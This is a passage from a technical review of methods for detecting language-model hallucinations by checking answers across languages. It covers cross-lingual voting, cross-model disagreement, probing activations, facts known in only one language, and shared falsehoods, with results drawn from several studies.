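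Whether the question language or the requested answer language matters more depends on the question set and the metric. On MMMLU, a professionally translated version of MMLU, accuracy was 19.8 points higher for English questions than for Hindi ones, while the requested answer language changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Faulty translations explain part of the gap between English and Hindi. On TriviaQA, both languages mattered, but the question language mattered more. On LSQA, a set of questions about facts tied to particular languages, the requested answer language mattered more than the question language, but the culture the facts came from mattered most.

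The verdict language cannot affect accuracy because the answer is already fixed. It also had little effect on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, changing the average AUROC by at most 0.02 on each set. It had more effect on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the actual share of right answers. The average calibration error was between 0.27 and 0.37 and varied by up to 0.04 with the verdict language. It was lowest with French instructions and highest with Korean or Chinese ones.

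A model's confidence in a particular answer can change far more. One model, asked in English when the Great Fire of London happened, correctly answered in French that it was in September 1666. Its confidence was 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, 0.18 in Korean and almost zero in Chinese and Hindi. Yeom and colleagues chose this example because it had the widest range among 109 candidates, so it is not typical. The words "True" and "False" stayed in English in every language version, which may also have contributed to such swings.

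Asking for the verdict in the same language as the answer generally raised AUROC on LSQA by about 0.03. But when the question and answer already share a language, as they usually do, the fitted effects add up to a gain of only 0.002 on LSQA and 0.006 on MMMLU. Asking for a single verdict in another language therefore lowers AUROC very little on these two sets, but does not improve it. Any advantage would have to come from combining verdicts, which Yeom and colleagues did not test. A system that combines them should not use the same confidence cutoff for every language.

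### Asking models that know one language best

A different model can also review the answer. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that several language-specialised models give each word of an answer. Its example is the false claim that the last Habsburg king of Spain was Philip II. Most models might give "Philip II" a fairly high probability, but a model trained on Spanish text should give "Charles II" a higher one.

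The method works as follows:

1. Small models, each trained on one language, measure the surprise of every word in the answer. The method rescales the figures using the words of the question, because some models are generally more surprised than others.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, estimates which languages' cultures are most relevant to the question and answer. This determines how much each specialised model counts as a "local".
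3. A word gets a high score if the locals' surprise differs from the other models', or if the models are surprised overall.
4. Llama 3.1 8B expands the high-scoring words into complete phrases, which the method marks as false.

Creo and colleagues tested it on answers in 14 languages in which people had marked the false passages. They measured the overlap between the two sets of markings as the text that both marked divided by the text that either marked. The scores were:

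| Language | Overlap | Language | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.417 | Basque | 0.311 |
| Catalan | 0.384 | Arabic | 0.309 |
| Swedish | 0.378 | English | 0.304 |
| Finnish | 0.359 | Czech | 0.257 |
| Farsi | 0.330 | Hindi | 0.257 |
| French | 0.318 | Spanish | 0.240 |
| German | 0.315 | Mandarin | 0.126 |

The method averages 0.31. Marking every word as false would score about 0.3, and other systems reach about 0.6, so the method locates false passages poorly. Its word scores are still somewhat informative, since their rank correlation with the human markings ranged from 0.11 in Mandarin to 0.42 in Italian, whereas marking every word would give 0. Part of the problem may be the cutoff, which Creo and colleagues tuned only on English. It selects almost every word that scores above the answer's average.

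The method also has the specialised models read the text in its original language. As Creo and colleagues acknowledge, a Spanish model may have learned who the right king is but fail to detect the error in a Hindi sentence. Its surprise then reflects the unfamiliar language more than the false claim. Translating the answer for each model would help, but it would introduce translation errors and make false passages hard to trace back to the original wording.

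### Reviewing compared with answering afresh

A model that answers afresh in another language does not see the first answer. If the two answers match, the model has reached the same answer twice, though possibly through the same mistake. A model that reviews a proposed answer may simply accept it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly picks random selection as the method least likely to reduce bias in a survey. When it reviews this choice in Chinese and Dutch, it defends it with plausible arguments. In English and Italian it rejects the choice, and the nine votes split five to four in favor of abstaining.

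Additional reviews are less useful when they share errors. Suppose a model reviews its answers in three languages, and each review accepts a wrong answer 40% of the time. All three will accept a wrong answer about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 40% of the time if they always make the same errors.

Aya-13B approved nearly all its answers when asked directly, but only about 27% after writing reviews in related languages. The procedure can change how readily a model approves an answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a different model does the reviewing, its errors may depend less on those of the model that answered. When Feng and colleagues had Aya-13B review GPT-4's answers, abstention accuracy on MMLU rose from 0.678 to 0.715 in low-resource languages but fell in high-resource languages.

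Having the model judge its answer true or false in other languages removes the need for a matcher, so the method also works for long answers that are hard to compare. A model may also recognise a fact in a language in which it could not recall it, which would reduce false alarms from knowledge gaps.

None of these studies compares having the model review its answer in other languages with having it answer independently in each language, using the same questions. The studies by Duwal and by Feng and colleagues both report Bengali results on multilingual versions of MMLU, but they used different models and measures. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same first answers, with the same number of model calls, and report how many wrong answers each method catches at equal coverage.

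## Whether several languages tell more than several samples in one

A system can use thirteen model calls to check an answer by asking the question thirteen more times in the user's language or once in each of thirteen languages. A fair test would use the same matcher for both checks, compare their AUROCs, and apply them to the same fixed answers so that better answers are not mistaken for better detection.

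Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested Rowen with a design close to this one, but Rowen's poor result there probably had little to do with language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, but they measured how often the final answer was right, not how well disagreement identified wrong answers.

### Thirteen samples or thirteen languages

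The experiments cover 17 languages and two question sets. The first, CLIKE, asks in 13 languages about general facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact also appears in the Wikipedia of the language in which the question is asked. Diskind and colleagues used about 18,000 CLIKE questions, based on about 2,000 entities. The second set, ECLeKTic, uses facts that each have a single home language.

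In a cross-lingual path, a prompt in the user's language tells the model to translate the question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. The strategies differ mainly in how the other language is chosen. Some always use English, and others let the model choose. In the most successful version, the model first reasons about where the fact probably comes from and then picks a language to match. Other strategies run several paths separately and have a language model combine the answers.

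The table gives accuracy in percent. For strategies with several paths, it also gives the share of questions on which at least one path was right.

| Strategy | CLIKE | CLIKE, at least one right | ECLeKTic | ECLeKTic, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 54.6 | | 38.4 | |
| Reasoning in the question language | 62.1 | | 44.6 | |
| Through English | 66.2 | | 47.6 | |
| Through a language chosen by likely origin | 70.4 | | 53.1 | |
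| Thirteen samples in the question language | 61.2 | 76.1 | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| Three languages the model expects to help | 70.6 | 78.2 | 54.8 | 64.5 |
| One path in each language | 72.3 | 86.3 | 54.0 | 79.3 |
| Thirteen paths, language chosen by likely origin | 75.0 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

On CLIKE, one path in each language scored 11 points higher than thirteen samples in the question language. A single path also beat the thirteen samples if the model first reasoned about where the fact came from. Diskind and colleagues also compared strategies by total input and output tokens, including those used to combine the answers. At every token count they tested on CLIKE, using other languages gave higher accuracy than using the same number of tokens in the question language, and results on ECLeKTic were similar.

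The table captions do not name the model. The standard errors are consistent with a sample of about 18,000 CLIKE answers, one per question, so the figures probably come from only one of the study's six models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast). Using other languages raised accuracy on ECLeKTic for all six. Diskind and colleagues switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in reasoning, so newer models that reason at length before answering might gain less.

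The benefit depends heavily on the user's language. On CLIKE questions in Japanese, one reasoning path in each language reached 72.1%, against 53.3% for thirteen paths in Japanese. In English the figures were 74.1% and 70.0%, and a single English path reached 72.6%. On ECLeKTic questions in English, thirteen English paths did slightly better than one in each language (53.9% against 50.8%), though the standard errors are about 2.5 points. Much of the average gain therefore seems to come from giving speakers of languages other than English access to facts that the model recalls better in another language. Rowen's main tests used English questions, where this experiment suggests there is much less to gain.

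### What the repeated samples were

In the CLIKE results table, a majority vote over thirteen same-language samples (61.2%) did no better than one reasoning path (62.1%). Voting usually helps, so this would be surprising if both used the same prompt, but they may not have. The table labels the thirteen samples as reasoning paths, whereas the list of strategies calls them "native", the name for the plain question, and the appendix gives them the plain question's prompt.

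If the thirteen samples used the plain prompt, their vote should be compared with the plain question's 54.6%, and voting raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The Hebrew results fit this reading better. In Hebrew, the vote got 54.4% right, compared with 49.4% for the plain question and 62.2% for a single reasoning path. A vote among thirteen reasoning paths should not normally score nearly eight points below a single path.

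The lead of thirteen languages over thirteen samples would then partly reflect the prompt, since only the cross-lingual paths would have had the model work through intermediate steps. The lead also depends on how the answers are combined. An alternative method that the CLIKE table labels "naive" gave 64.0% for the same-language samples and 71.0% for the thirteen languages, which narrows the lead to 7 points.

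### Two ways to combine the answers

Diskind and colleagues used a language model to choose among the answers instead of counting votes with a program. In the majority version, they gave the model all the answers and told it to choose the most frequent one. In the minority-aware version, they told it to consider every answer and justify its choice, and warned that the right answer may not be the most common one because better information on the subject may be available in some languages.

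If thirteen reasoning paths, one of them in Spanish, each name a different university, a vote can't decide between them. But a model that identifies the subject as an Argentine lawyer can still choose the Spanish answer. In one of the paper's examples, about the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz, reasoning in English produced the University of Buenos Aires, and reasoning in Spanish produced the right answer, the National University of La Plata.

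The two rules performed almost equally. With one path in each language, the minority-aware rule scored 54.0% on ECLeKTic and the majority rule 53.4%. On CLIKE, the majority rule was ahead by 0.2 points. Both left many right answers unused. On CLIKE, at least one of the thirteen languages gave the right answer for 86.3% of questions, but the vote picked it for only 72.3%. The 86.3% overstates what a better rule could achieve, because with thirteen attempts, some right answers will be lucky guesses.

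Answering in two languages within one response added almost nothing. When the model answered first in a language of its choice and then in English, its answer stayed the same in 99% of cases. The second answer was evidently not independent of the first, since the first was already in the model's context. A detector should therefore query the model in a separate call for each language, or it will find agreement almost every time.

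### Scatter and same-language voting

Piratla and colleagues concluded that most cross-lingual errors are random variation around an answer that the model also tends to give in the fact's home language. If so, repeated sampling in the user's language should recover that answer. It largely did on ECLeKTic, where thirteen same-language samples reached 50.6%, almost the same as one path through the fact's home language when the prompt named that language (51.0%). This would be expected if the model had the same knowledge in the user's language, but in a less stable form.

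Thirteen samples may still be too few when the model only slightly favors the right answer. If there are two possible answers and each try has a 55% chance of being right, a majority vote among thirteen is right only about 64% of the time. If the model is right 80% of the time in a stronger language, a single call in that language is more accurate than the thirteen-sample vote in the weaker one. Scatter alone could therefore explain why switching languages is more efficient.

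It is also possible that some errors stay fixed within a language but differ between languages. Suppose that each answer is a number, such as a year, and that its error has two independent parts. One part, with variance $L$, depends on the language and stays the same when the model answers again. The other, with variance $W$, changes with every sample. The average of $n$ answers then has an error variance of

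$$L + \frac{W}{n} \ \text{ in one language}, \qquad \frac{L+W}{n} \ \text{ with one answer in each of } n \text{ languages.}$$

With $L = W = 1$ and $n = 13$, the variance is 1.08 if all thirteen samples are in one language and 0.15 if each is in a different language. If $L$ is zero, the variance is 0.08 either way, so using more languages doesn't help. When the fixed part is large enough to change the model's favourite answer, the error is biased in Piratla and colleagues' sense. CLIKE may contain more such errors than their estimate of 5 to 10% suggests. But because of the uncertainty about the prompts, it is impossible to tell how much of the 11-point lead comes from fixed errors and how much from extra reasoning or stronger languages.

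### Better answers can come with worse warnings

As with MKA, higher accuracy does not by itself show better detection. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and flag 300 of them, with these invented results:

| | Thirteen samples | Thirteen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before the check | 600 | 720 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 of 400 (60%) | 168 of 280 (60%) |
| Right answers flagged | 60 of 600 (10%) | 132 of 720 (18%) |
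| AUROC of the flag | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of the 700 answers given | 77% | 84% |

The system with thirteen languages gives more correct answers at the same coverage, so it is the better one to use. But its disagreements are a less reliable sign of error, because they flag more correct answers.

The minority-aware rule helps when only a few languages produce the right answer, but a detector that treats disagreement as a warning would flag that answer. An agreement check works well only when most languages give the right answer, even though one language is enough to find it.

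### How often wrong answers match

Diskind and colleagues also measured how often the model's final answers agree when a user asks the same question in two languages. For the plain question, the answers agreed in 49.8% of pairs, as judged by a model. With one path in each language, agreement rose to 74.1%. Higher accuracy necessarily accounts for some of that rise.

To separate the two effects, they sorted the pairs into those where both answers were right, one was right or neither was. They then asked what agreement would be if each group kept its old rate and only the sizes of the groups changed:

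$$\text{expected agreement} = \sum_s P_{\text{old}}(\text{match} \mid s)\, P_{\text{new}}(s).$$

The observed 74.1% is 6.0 points above the 68.1% that accuracy explains. Reasoning in the question language produced an excess of only 1.7 points. Statistical tests that control for the three groups confirm both differences. The first excess is probably larger because a French question and an Arabic question both go through the same thirteen languages, so the model combines similar sets of answers.

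For a detector, the important number is how often two wrong answers match, because the check misses those errors. The published consistency results do not give it, but they allow a rough estimate. Assume that two right answers always match and that a right answer never matches a wrong one. Let $a$ be the accuracy (0.546 for the plain question), $C$ the agreement (0.498) and $b$ the unknown share of pairs in which both answers are right. Both answers are then wrong in $1 - 2a + b$ of pairs, and they match in $C - b$. Three possible values of $b$ give:

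| Both answers right | Wrong pairs that match | Wrong answers that draw a disagreement | Right answers that draw a disagreement | AUROC of one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 57% | 67% | 36% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 32% | 78% | 27% | 0.76 |
| 45% | 13% | 89% | 18% | 0.86 |

The estimate also assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures come from the same model and that every language pair is about average. Even so, the range from 0.66 to 0.86 shows that we can conclude little about detection from the published figures.

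They do suggest that the extra agreement makes errors harder to detect. Under the same assumptions, if both plain answers are right in 40% of pairs, the share of wrong pairs that match rises from 32% to about 65% once the model combines answers from all thirteen languages. A system that has already used other languages to find its answer would then catch fewer of the remaining errors by asking the original question in another language.

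### Spending the calls on a second model

A different model can also supply evidence that repeated samples lack. In Rowen, comparing answers across two models worked about as well as comparing them across two languages. When Xue and colleagues added answers from a second model to the samples, their estimate of the best possible detector's performance rose clearly. On TriviaQA, it rose even when the second model was weaker than the first, Llama 3 70B.

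A much simpler score came close to the same limit. It is a weighted average of two rates, the disagreement among the first model's own answers and the disagreement between its answers and the verifier's. Since a 70-billion-parameter verifier adds about ten times the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xue and colleagues also proposed a cheaper version in two stages:

1. Sample the first model several times. If its answers agree closely, accept the answer, and if they disagree strongly, flag it.
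2. Call the verifier only for the cases in between, and flag the answer if the two models disagree too much.

This saves calls but accepts any error that the first model repeats across its samples. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues object to it for this reason in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. In their data, disagreement between models became less informative as a model's own samples varied more. If the same holds for languages, a system should use its check languages on answers that look stable as well as on doubtful ones.

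Their comparison of ten answers from one model with two from each of five comes closest to the equal-budget test that cross-lingual methods need. If $s_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity among the model's own answers and $s_{\text{panel}}$ is the average similarity between its answers and those of all five models, then

$$AU = 1 - s_{\text{own}}, \qquad TU = 1 - s_{\text{panel}}, \qquad EU = TU - AU.$$

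$AU$ measures the disagreement within one model, $EU$ the additional disagreement between models, and $TU$ the total. Suppose one model always answers 1998 and the other four each give a different year. If identical answers have similarity 1 and different answers have similarity 0, then $AU$ is 0 and $TU$ is $1 - (1+0+0+0+0)/5 = 0.8$. Comparing the models would therefore flag an answer that looks consistent when the first model is sampled repeatedly.

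Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. On average, $TU$ had a higher AUROC than $AU$ on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA and smaller on TruthfulQA and on mathematics problems. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The gains from abstaining were smaller. When the systems answered only the 80% of questions they were most confident about, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 66.2% with $AU$ to 69.2% with $TU$. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 57.5% on Natural Questions and fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA.

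Disagreement between models was most informative on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Across tasks, the AUROC of $EU$ had a correlation of 0.72 with this overlap and −0.72 with the number of extra questions that someone could answer by always picking the right model. When models answer different questions correctly, one may be right while the others disagree with it.

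The same reasoning may apply to languages. In Diskind and colleagues' experiment, asking in thirteen languages raised the share of CLIKE questions answered correctly at least once by 10 percentage points over sampling repeatedly in one language. This variety helps in finding facts, but it may also make disagreement between languages a less reliable sign of error. This is still a hypothesis, because the correlations come from about ten tasks and concern models rather than languages.

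This test could be repeated with five languages instead of five models. It should then include a third condition, with five rewordings of the question in the user's language, to show whether a gain requires translation or only a change of wording.

### Reasoning in English

For a user who asks in a language with little training text, English alone may provide much of the benefit of using several languages. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages with multiple-choice questions, which avoid the need to match free-form answers. When the question stayed in a low-resource language but the model reasoned in English, the uncertainty estimates improved substantially and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the language the model writes in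 matters more than the language of the question.

In Yeom and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing the language of the instruction asking for a verdict barely affected AUROC. The two results are compatible, because the answer there was already fixed and the model wrote no reasoning. Changing the language may help only while the model is still working out its answer.

A comparison between one language and several should include repeated samples in which the model reasons in English. Otherwise, a gain that seems to come from using many languages could come from English alone. On CLIKE, a single reasoning path in English raised accuracy by 4.1 points over reasoning in the question's language, while using all thirteen languages raised it by 10.2 points. These results are for accuracy, but English could also account for some of the gain in a test of hallucination detection.

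Alfarano and colleagues also found that the best measure of uncertainty depended on model size, with word probabilities working best in smaller models and the model's stated confidence working best in larger ones. Both measures require much less computation than generating a dozen extra answers, so a cross-lingual check has to outperform both of them and same-language resampling.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

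Anyone with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs of error without asking the question again. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether an answer is right. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the probe learns how much weight $\alpha_\ell$ to give the activations $h^{(\ell)}$ of each one:

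$$\hat p = \sigma\!\left(v^\top \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b\right).$$

Here $v$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe only on French questions and answers, then tested it in five other languages.

For Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of open factual questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish, and 0.70 in English when it read the activations at the end of the answer. Probes trained directly on Polish and English scored 0.09 and 0.08 higher. When the probe read the activations before the model had written anything, it still scored between 0.67 and 0.73 in these four languages, so a system could decide to search or abstain before generating an answer.

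The probe's confidence values carried over less well. Its average calibration error was 0.12 in French and between 0.20 and 0.24 in the other three languages. A cutoff chosen in French would therefore need adjusting for the other languages, even Spanish, where the probe ranked answers just as well.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*. Their detectors trained on English activations worked poorly in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Adding training examples in the tested language largely fixed the problem. Within a single language, activation-based detectors did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy.

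The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Datta and colleagues used the final layer at the first generated word, while Kyriakou and colleagues' probe could draw on every layer, and the middle ones held the most useful information. Earlier research suggests that layers near the output are more specific to one language. The languages also differ, since Spanish is much closer to French than Bengali is to English. Datta and colleagues' factual questions covered only capitals, countries and official languages, so their detectors may have learned patterns particular to those subjects. Training both kinds of probe on the same questions and languages would show which of these differences matter.

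## Facts known in only one language, and errors shared by all

A cross-lingual check treats agreement between languages as a sign that an answer is true. This fails when a model can recall a fact in only one language, because the right answer then differs from the wrong answers in the other languages. It also fails when the model has learned the same falsehood in every language, because the wrong answers then all agree.

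### Questions built from one language's Wikipedia

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, built a question set to measure the first problem. One of their examples asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. German websites often name Tobias Meister, but little text in other languages does. They made the questions in four steps:

1. For each of twelve languages, they sampled 100 Wikipedia articles with no counterpart in the other eleven. Each article had at least 100 views in 2023.
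2. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences.
3. Annotators removed questions about science or general knowledge and added any missing context. "Survivor" in a Hebrew question, for example, became "the Israeli adaptation of Survivor".
4. They translated the questions into the other eleven languages by machine, and a second group of annotators corrected the translations.

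This left 384 questions, from 16 with German as the home language to 64 with Hindi, or 4,608 counting every language version. (Piratla and colleagues used a somewhat larger version.)

Goldman and colleagues' method assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means people have written little about the subject in that language. But a topic with only a Hindi article can still have plenty of English coverage on news sites. They also built a version from heavily read articles that were missing in at least one language, and the models ranked in the same order on both versions.

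They report two measures. Overall success, which Piratla and colleagues call the transfer score, requires right answers in both languages. The transfer rate counts only questions the model gets right in the home language, and gives the share it also gets right elsewhere. Dividing the first by the second gives accuracy in the home language:

| Model | Overall success | Transfer rate | Right in the home language |
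|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Piratla and colleagues later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and when asked a plain question, neither did better than the best of the models tested earlier. The comparison is rough because the test setups differed.

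### What the transfer rate means for a detector

If a user asks in the home language and gets a right answer, the answer in the check language contradicts it whenever the fact fails to transfer. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, that happens in about 35% of cases. The true figure may be nearer 38%, because the average seems to include the home language, where transfer is 100% by definition. In the earlier example, 30% of answers are wrong and 80% of those draw a disagreement. With a false alarm rate of 35%, only about half of the flagged answers in that example are wrong.

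The transfer rate depends heavily on the pair of languages. Facts transferred from German to Indonesian every time, but from Portuguese to Japanese in only 23.5% of cases. The latter figure matches four right answers out of seventeen, so figures for single pairs are rough. If the 23.5% rate held up, checking Portuguese facts in Japanese would flag about 76% of right answers, close to the 80% of wrong answers flagged in the example.

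A vote among several languages doesn't solve this if the model is weak in most of them. Suppose a system withholds an answer unless the model gives the same answer in at least three of five other languages, and that recall in each language is independent of the others. If the model recalls the fact 65% of the time in each language, the system keeps 76% of right answers. At 25%, it keeps only 10%. Diskind and colleagues tried a minority-aware rule meant for such cases, but it did hardly any better than a majority vote.

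Bandarkar and colleagues found that transfer was highest between languages that share a script, whether or not they are related. A check language in the same script as the question should therefore raise fewer false alarms, but it may also share more of the question language's errors. Ding and colleagues give this as the reason German was a worse check on English than Chinese was.

Using a larger model does not necessarily reduce the problem. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that overall success kept rising with size, but the transfer rate levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, and a model five times larger added only about 7 points. The larger models improved mostly by knowing more facts in the home language, so a cross-lingual check would have more correct answers to reject.

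### Answers found and then lost

A model may retrieve a fact but still fail to answer in a particular language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in two small open models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. It used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The questions cover 2,619 facts in 17 languages. LLaMA2 supports twelve of these languages and BLOOM supports seven.

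When someone asks LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the English word "Ottawa" ranks highly in the middle layers, but the Chinese word for Toronto overtakes it in the last layers, and the model answers Toronto. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on average across wrong answers. The model first identifies the relation the question concerns, then retrieves the answer in a form largely independent of the question's language (between layers 12 and 28 in LLaMA2), and finally converts it into that language. The right answer rises in the ranking during retrieval, but a wrong one overtakes it during conversion.

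To test whether the last layers cause the loss, they replaced them with a simpler calculation. With $h_n$ for the activations at a late layer $n$ and $h_N$ for those at the final layer, they fitted a linear map for each language,

$$h_N \approx W h_n + b,$$

using up to 25 correctly answered questions per relation. Bypassing the last layers in this way raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. This supports the explanation, but the gains amount to only about a sixth of LLaMA2's errors and a seventh of BLOOM's. The rest may be facts the models never retrieved, or losses that a linear map cannot repair.

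*Paths Not Taken* (2025) separates these two cases. In its account, models first retrieve a fact through English-centred steps and then translate it. Some errors occur even after the model has formed the right answer in English, and others occur because it never forms that answer.

If the model loses the answer while converting it into the user's language, asking in English can expose the error and may supply the correction. If it loses the answer while converting it into the check language, the disagreement casts doubt on a correct answer. If the model never formed the right answer, a second language may just produce another guess. A detector that sees only the output text can't tell which of these happened. LLaMA2 and BLOOM are old and small, so conversion losses may be rarer in current models.

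### Confidence in the language of the fact

The knowledge gap also affects confidence measures that use one language at a time. *MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three such measures in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai: the average probability of the answer's words, the probability that the model labels its answer true, and the confidence it states as a number.

They compared general questions with the 857 culture-specific questions in LSQA, a dataset that Yeom and colleagues later used. GPT-4 wrote the LSQA questions and translated each into the other four languages.

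On general questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all five languages. GPT-3.5's AUROC, averaged over the methods and four question sets, was between 0.68 and 0.71 in each language. Calibration varied more, with an average error of 23 percentage points in English and 41 in Thai.

On LSQA, Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate when a question about a culture was asked in that culture's language, and its word probabilities also predicted its errors better. The effect was weaker for the other two confidence measures. A low word probability in Thai can therefore mean that the model is guessing, or that it learned the fact in French.

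### Measuring the language instead of the answer

A cross-lingual detector may appear to work because it identifies languages in which the model is weak. Suppose a system checks Spanish answers in Portuguese and Bengali answers in Nepali. The model is right more often in Spanish, and Spanish and Portuguese answers also agree more often. In these invented results, the check carries no information about any particular answer:

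| Question language | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Bengali | 360 of 600 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Both together | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 1,200 (33%) |

Within each language, the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Pooling the two languages raises it to 0.58, because a flag mostly indicates that the question was in Bengali. A system could get the same result without asking each question a second time, by assigning lower confidence to Bengali answers.

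Mixing kinds of facts has the same effect. Questions about local subjects are harder, and they also produce more disagreement because the facts transfer poorly between languages. A test should therefore report AUROC separately for each language pair, and separately for facts covered mainly in one language and facts covered in many. It should also compare the detector with a baseline that uses only the question's language and subject.

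A system can correct for a weak check language only if it knows how accurate the model is in that language, but most languages have no test sets with answers. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026) tried to estimate accuracy without such test sets in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*. They tested eleven models on eight Turkic languages, four of them in two scripts, with English and Russian for comparison.

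They use "inconsistency" to mean variation in the model's certainty across questions in one language, not disagreement between languages. They computed the average entropy of the model's next-word predictions for each answer, then the standard deviation of those averages across all the questions in that language. They expected a model to be about equally certain on every question in a language it knows, and more certain on some questions than on others in a language it doesn't.

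The standard deviation had a correlation of −0.54 with accuracy, slightly stronger than the −0.49 for the average entropy, but it added little to a combined estimate. The model's scores in English and Russian, together with a ratio describing how well its token vocabulary covers the language, explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the entropy measure raised this to 75%. When the researchers predicted results for a model left out of the fitting, adding the measure lowered the variation explained from 67% to 55%.

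The full estimate was off by 7.7 percentage points on average. It correctly identified which of two languages a model handles better 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help a system avoid a very weak check language, but it is too imprecise for fine distinctions. Even the script can matter. On identical Kazakh questions, the models were 7.6 points more accurate in Cyrillic than in Latin script.

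### When the right answer depends on the country

Answers in different languages can disagree even when both are right. For example, the minimum age for buying beer is 16 in Germany and 20 in Japan. If a user asks for the minimum age without naming a country, a model may reasonably answer 16 in German and 20 in Japanese, since a German speaker is probably asking about Germany and a Japanese speaker about Japan. A detector would still flag the disagreement as a possible hallucination.

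The simplest precaution is to put the country into the question before translating it, as ECLeKTic's annotators did with "Survivor". This works only if the system can identify the country. English, Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries, so an answer can also be wrong for the user even when the model gives the same answer in every language. An English question about emergency numbers may get the American answer, 911, from a model that defaults to the most common case.

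Facts that change over time, such as Messi's club, cause similar conflicts, but in these cases at least one of the two answers is out of date. Xing and colleagues scored how recent each answer was and correlated these scores between pairs of languages. The average correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.51, so an up-to-date answer in one language was only moderately good evidence of an up-to-date answer in another.

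### Accepting the same falsehood

The estimates of how often a model's wrong answers match across languages vary widely, and they concern answers to questions. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models reject false statements, a task closer to the methods in which a model reviews a proposed answer in other languages.

The researchers took 500 facts from Wikidata, each linking a subject to an object through a property, such as Canada to Ottawa through "capital". They made four false versions of each fact by replacing the subject or the object with something random or related. For example, a random replacement might give "violin" as the capital of Canada, and a related one might give "Paris". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each true and false version as a sentence in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. Five models then judged each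 of the 20,000 sentences true or false.

Llama 3.1 8B did well in every language on the true statements. On false statements with a related subject, the results were very different:

| Language | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 24% |
| German | 85% | 44% |
| Korean | 88% | 71% |
| Japanese | 88% | 70% |

The high scores on true statements in Korean and Japanese partly reflect a tendency to accept almost any statement. Llama accepted true statements only 18 percentage points more often than false ones in these languages, compared with 56 points in English. Mistral Nemo had a similar but smaller weakness. Qwen3-14B had the opposite bias and accepted only 22% of true statements in Korean. A review in another language can therefore accept false statements or reject true ones, depending on how readily the model labels statements as true in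 that language.

If Llama accepts 71% of a set of false statements in Korean and 70% of the same set in Japanese, it must accept at least 41% in both languages. Checking its Korean answers against its Japanese ones would therefore miss at least 58% of the false statements it accepts in Korean.

Park and colleagues also measured how far the correct judgements in two languages overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of statements that a model judges correctly in each language, the Jaccard similarity is

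$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

For false statements, the languages fell into two clusters in both Llama and Mistral, with the European languages in one and Korean and Japanese in the other. Neither model showed such clusters for true statements. Gemini showed no strong clusters for either kind.

Differences in accuracy explain part of this pattern. Llama's accuracy averaged 64% in the five European languages other than English and 30% in the two Asian ones. Sets of correctly judged statements of those sizes can't have a similarity above 0.46, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. The clusters still suggest that Japanese would be a poor check on a Korean answer from these two models, but they don't show that the models accept the same falsehoods in every language. "Language family" is also a loose name for the clusters, since linguists don't generally class Korean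 and Japanese as one family.

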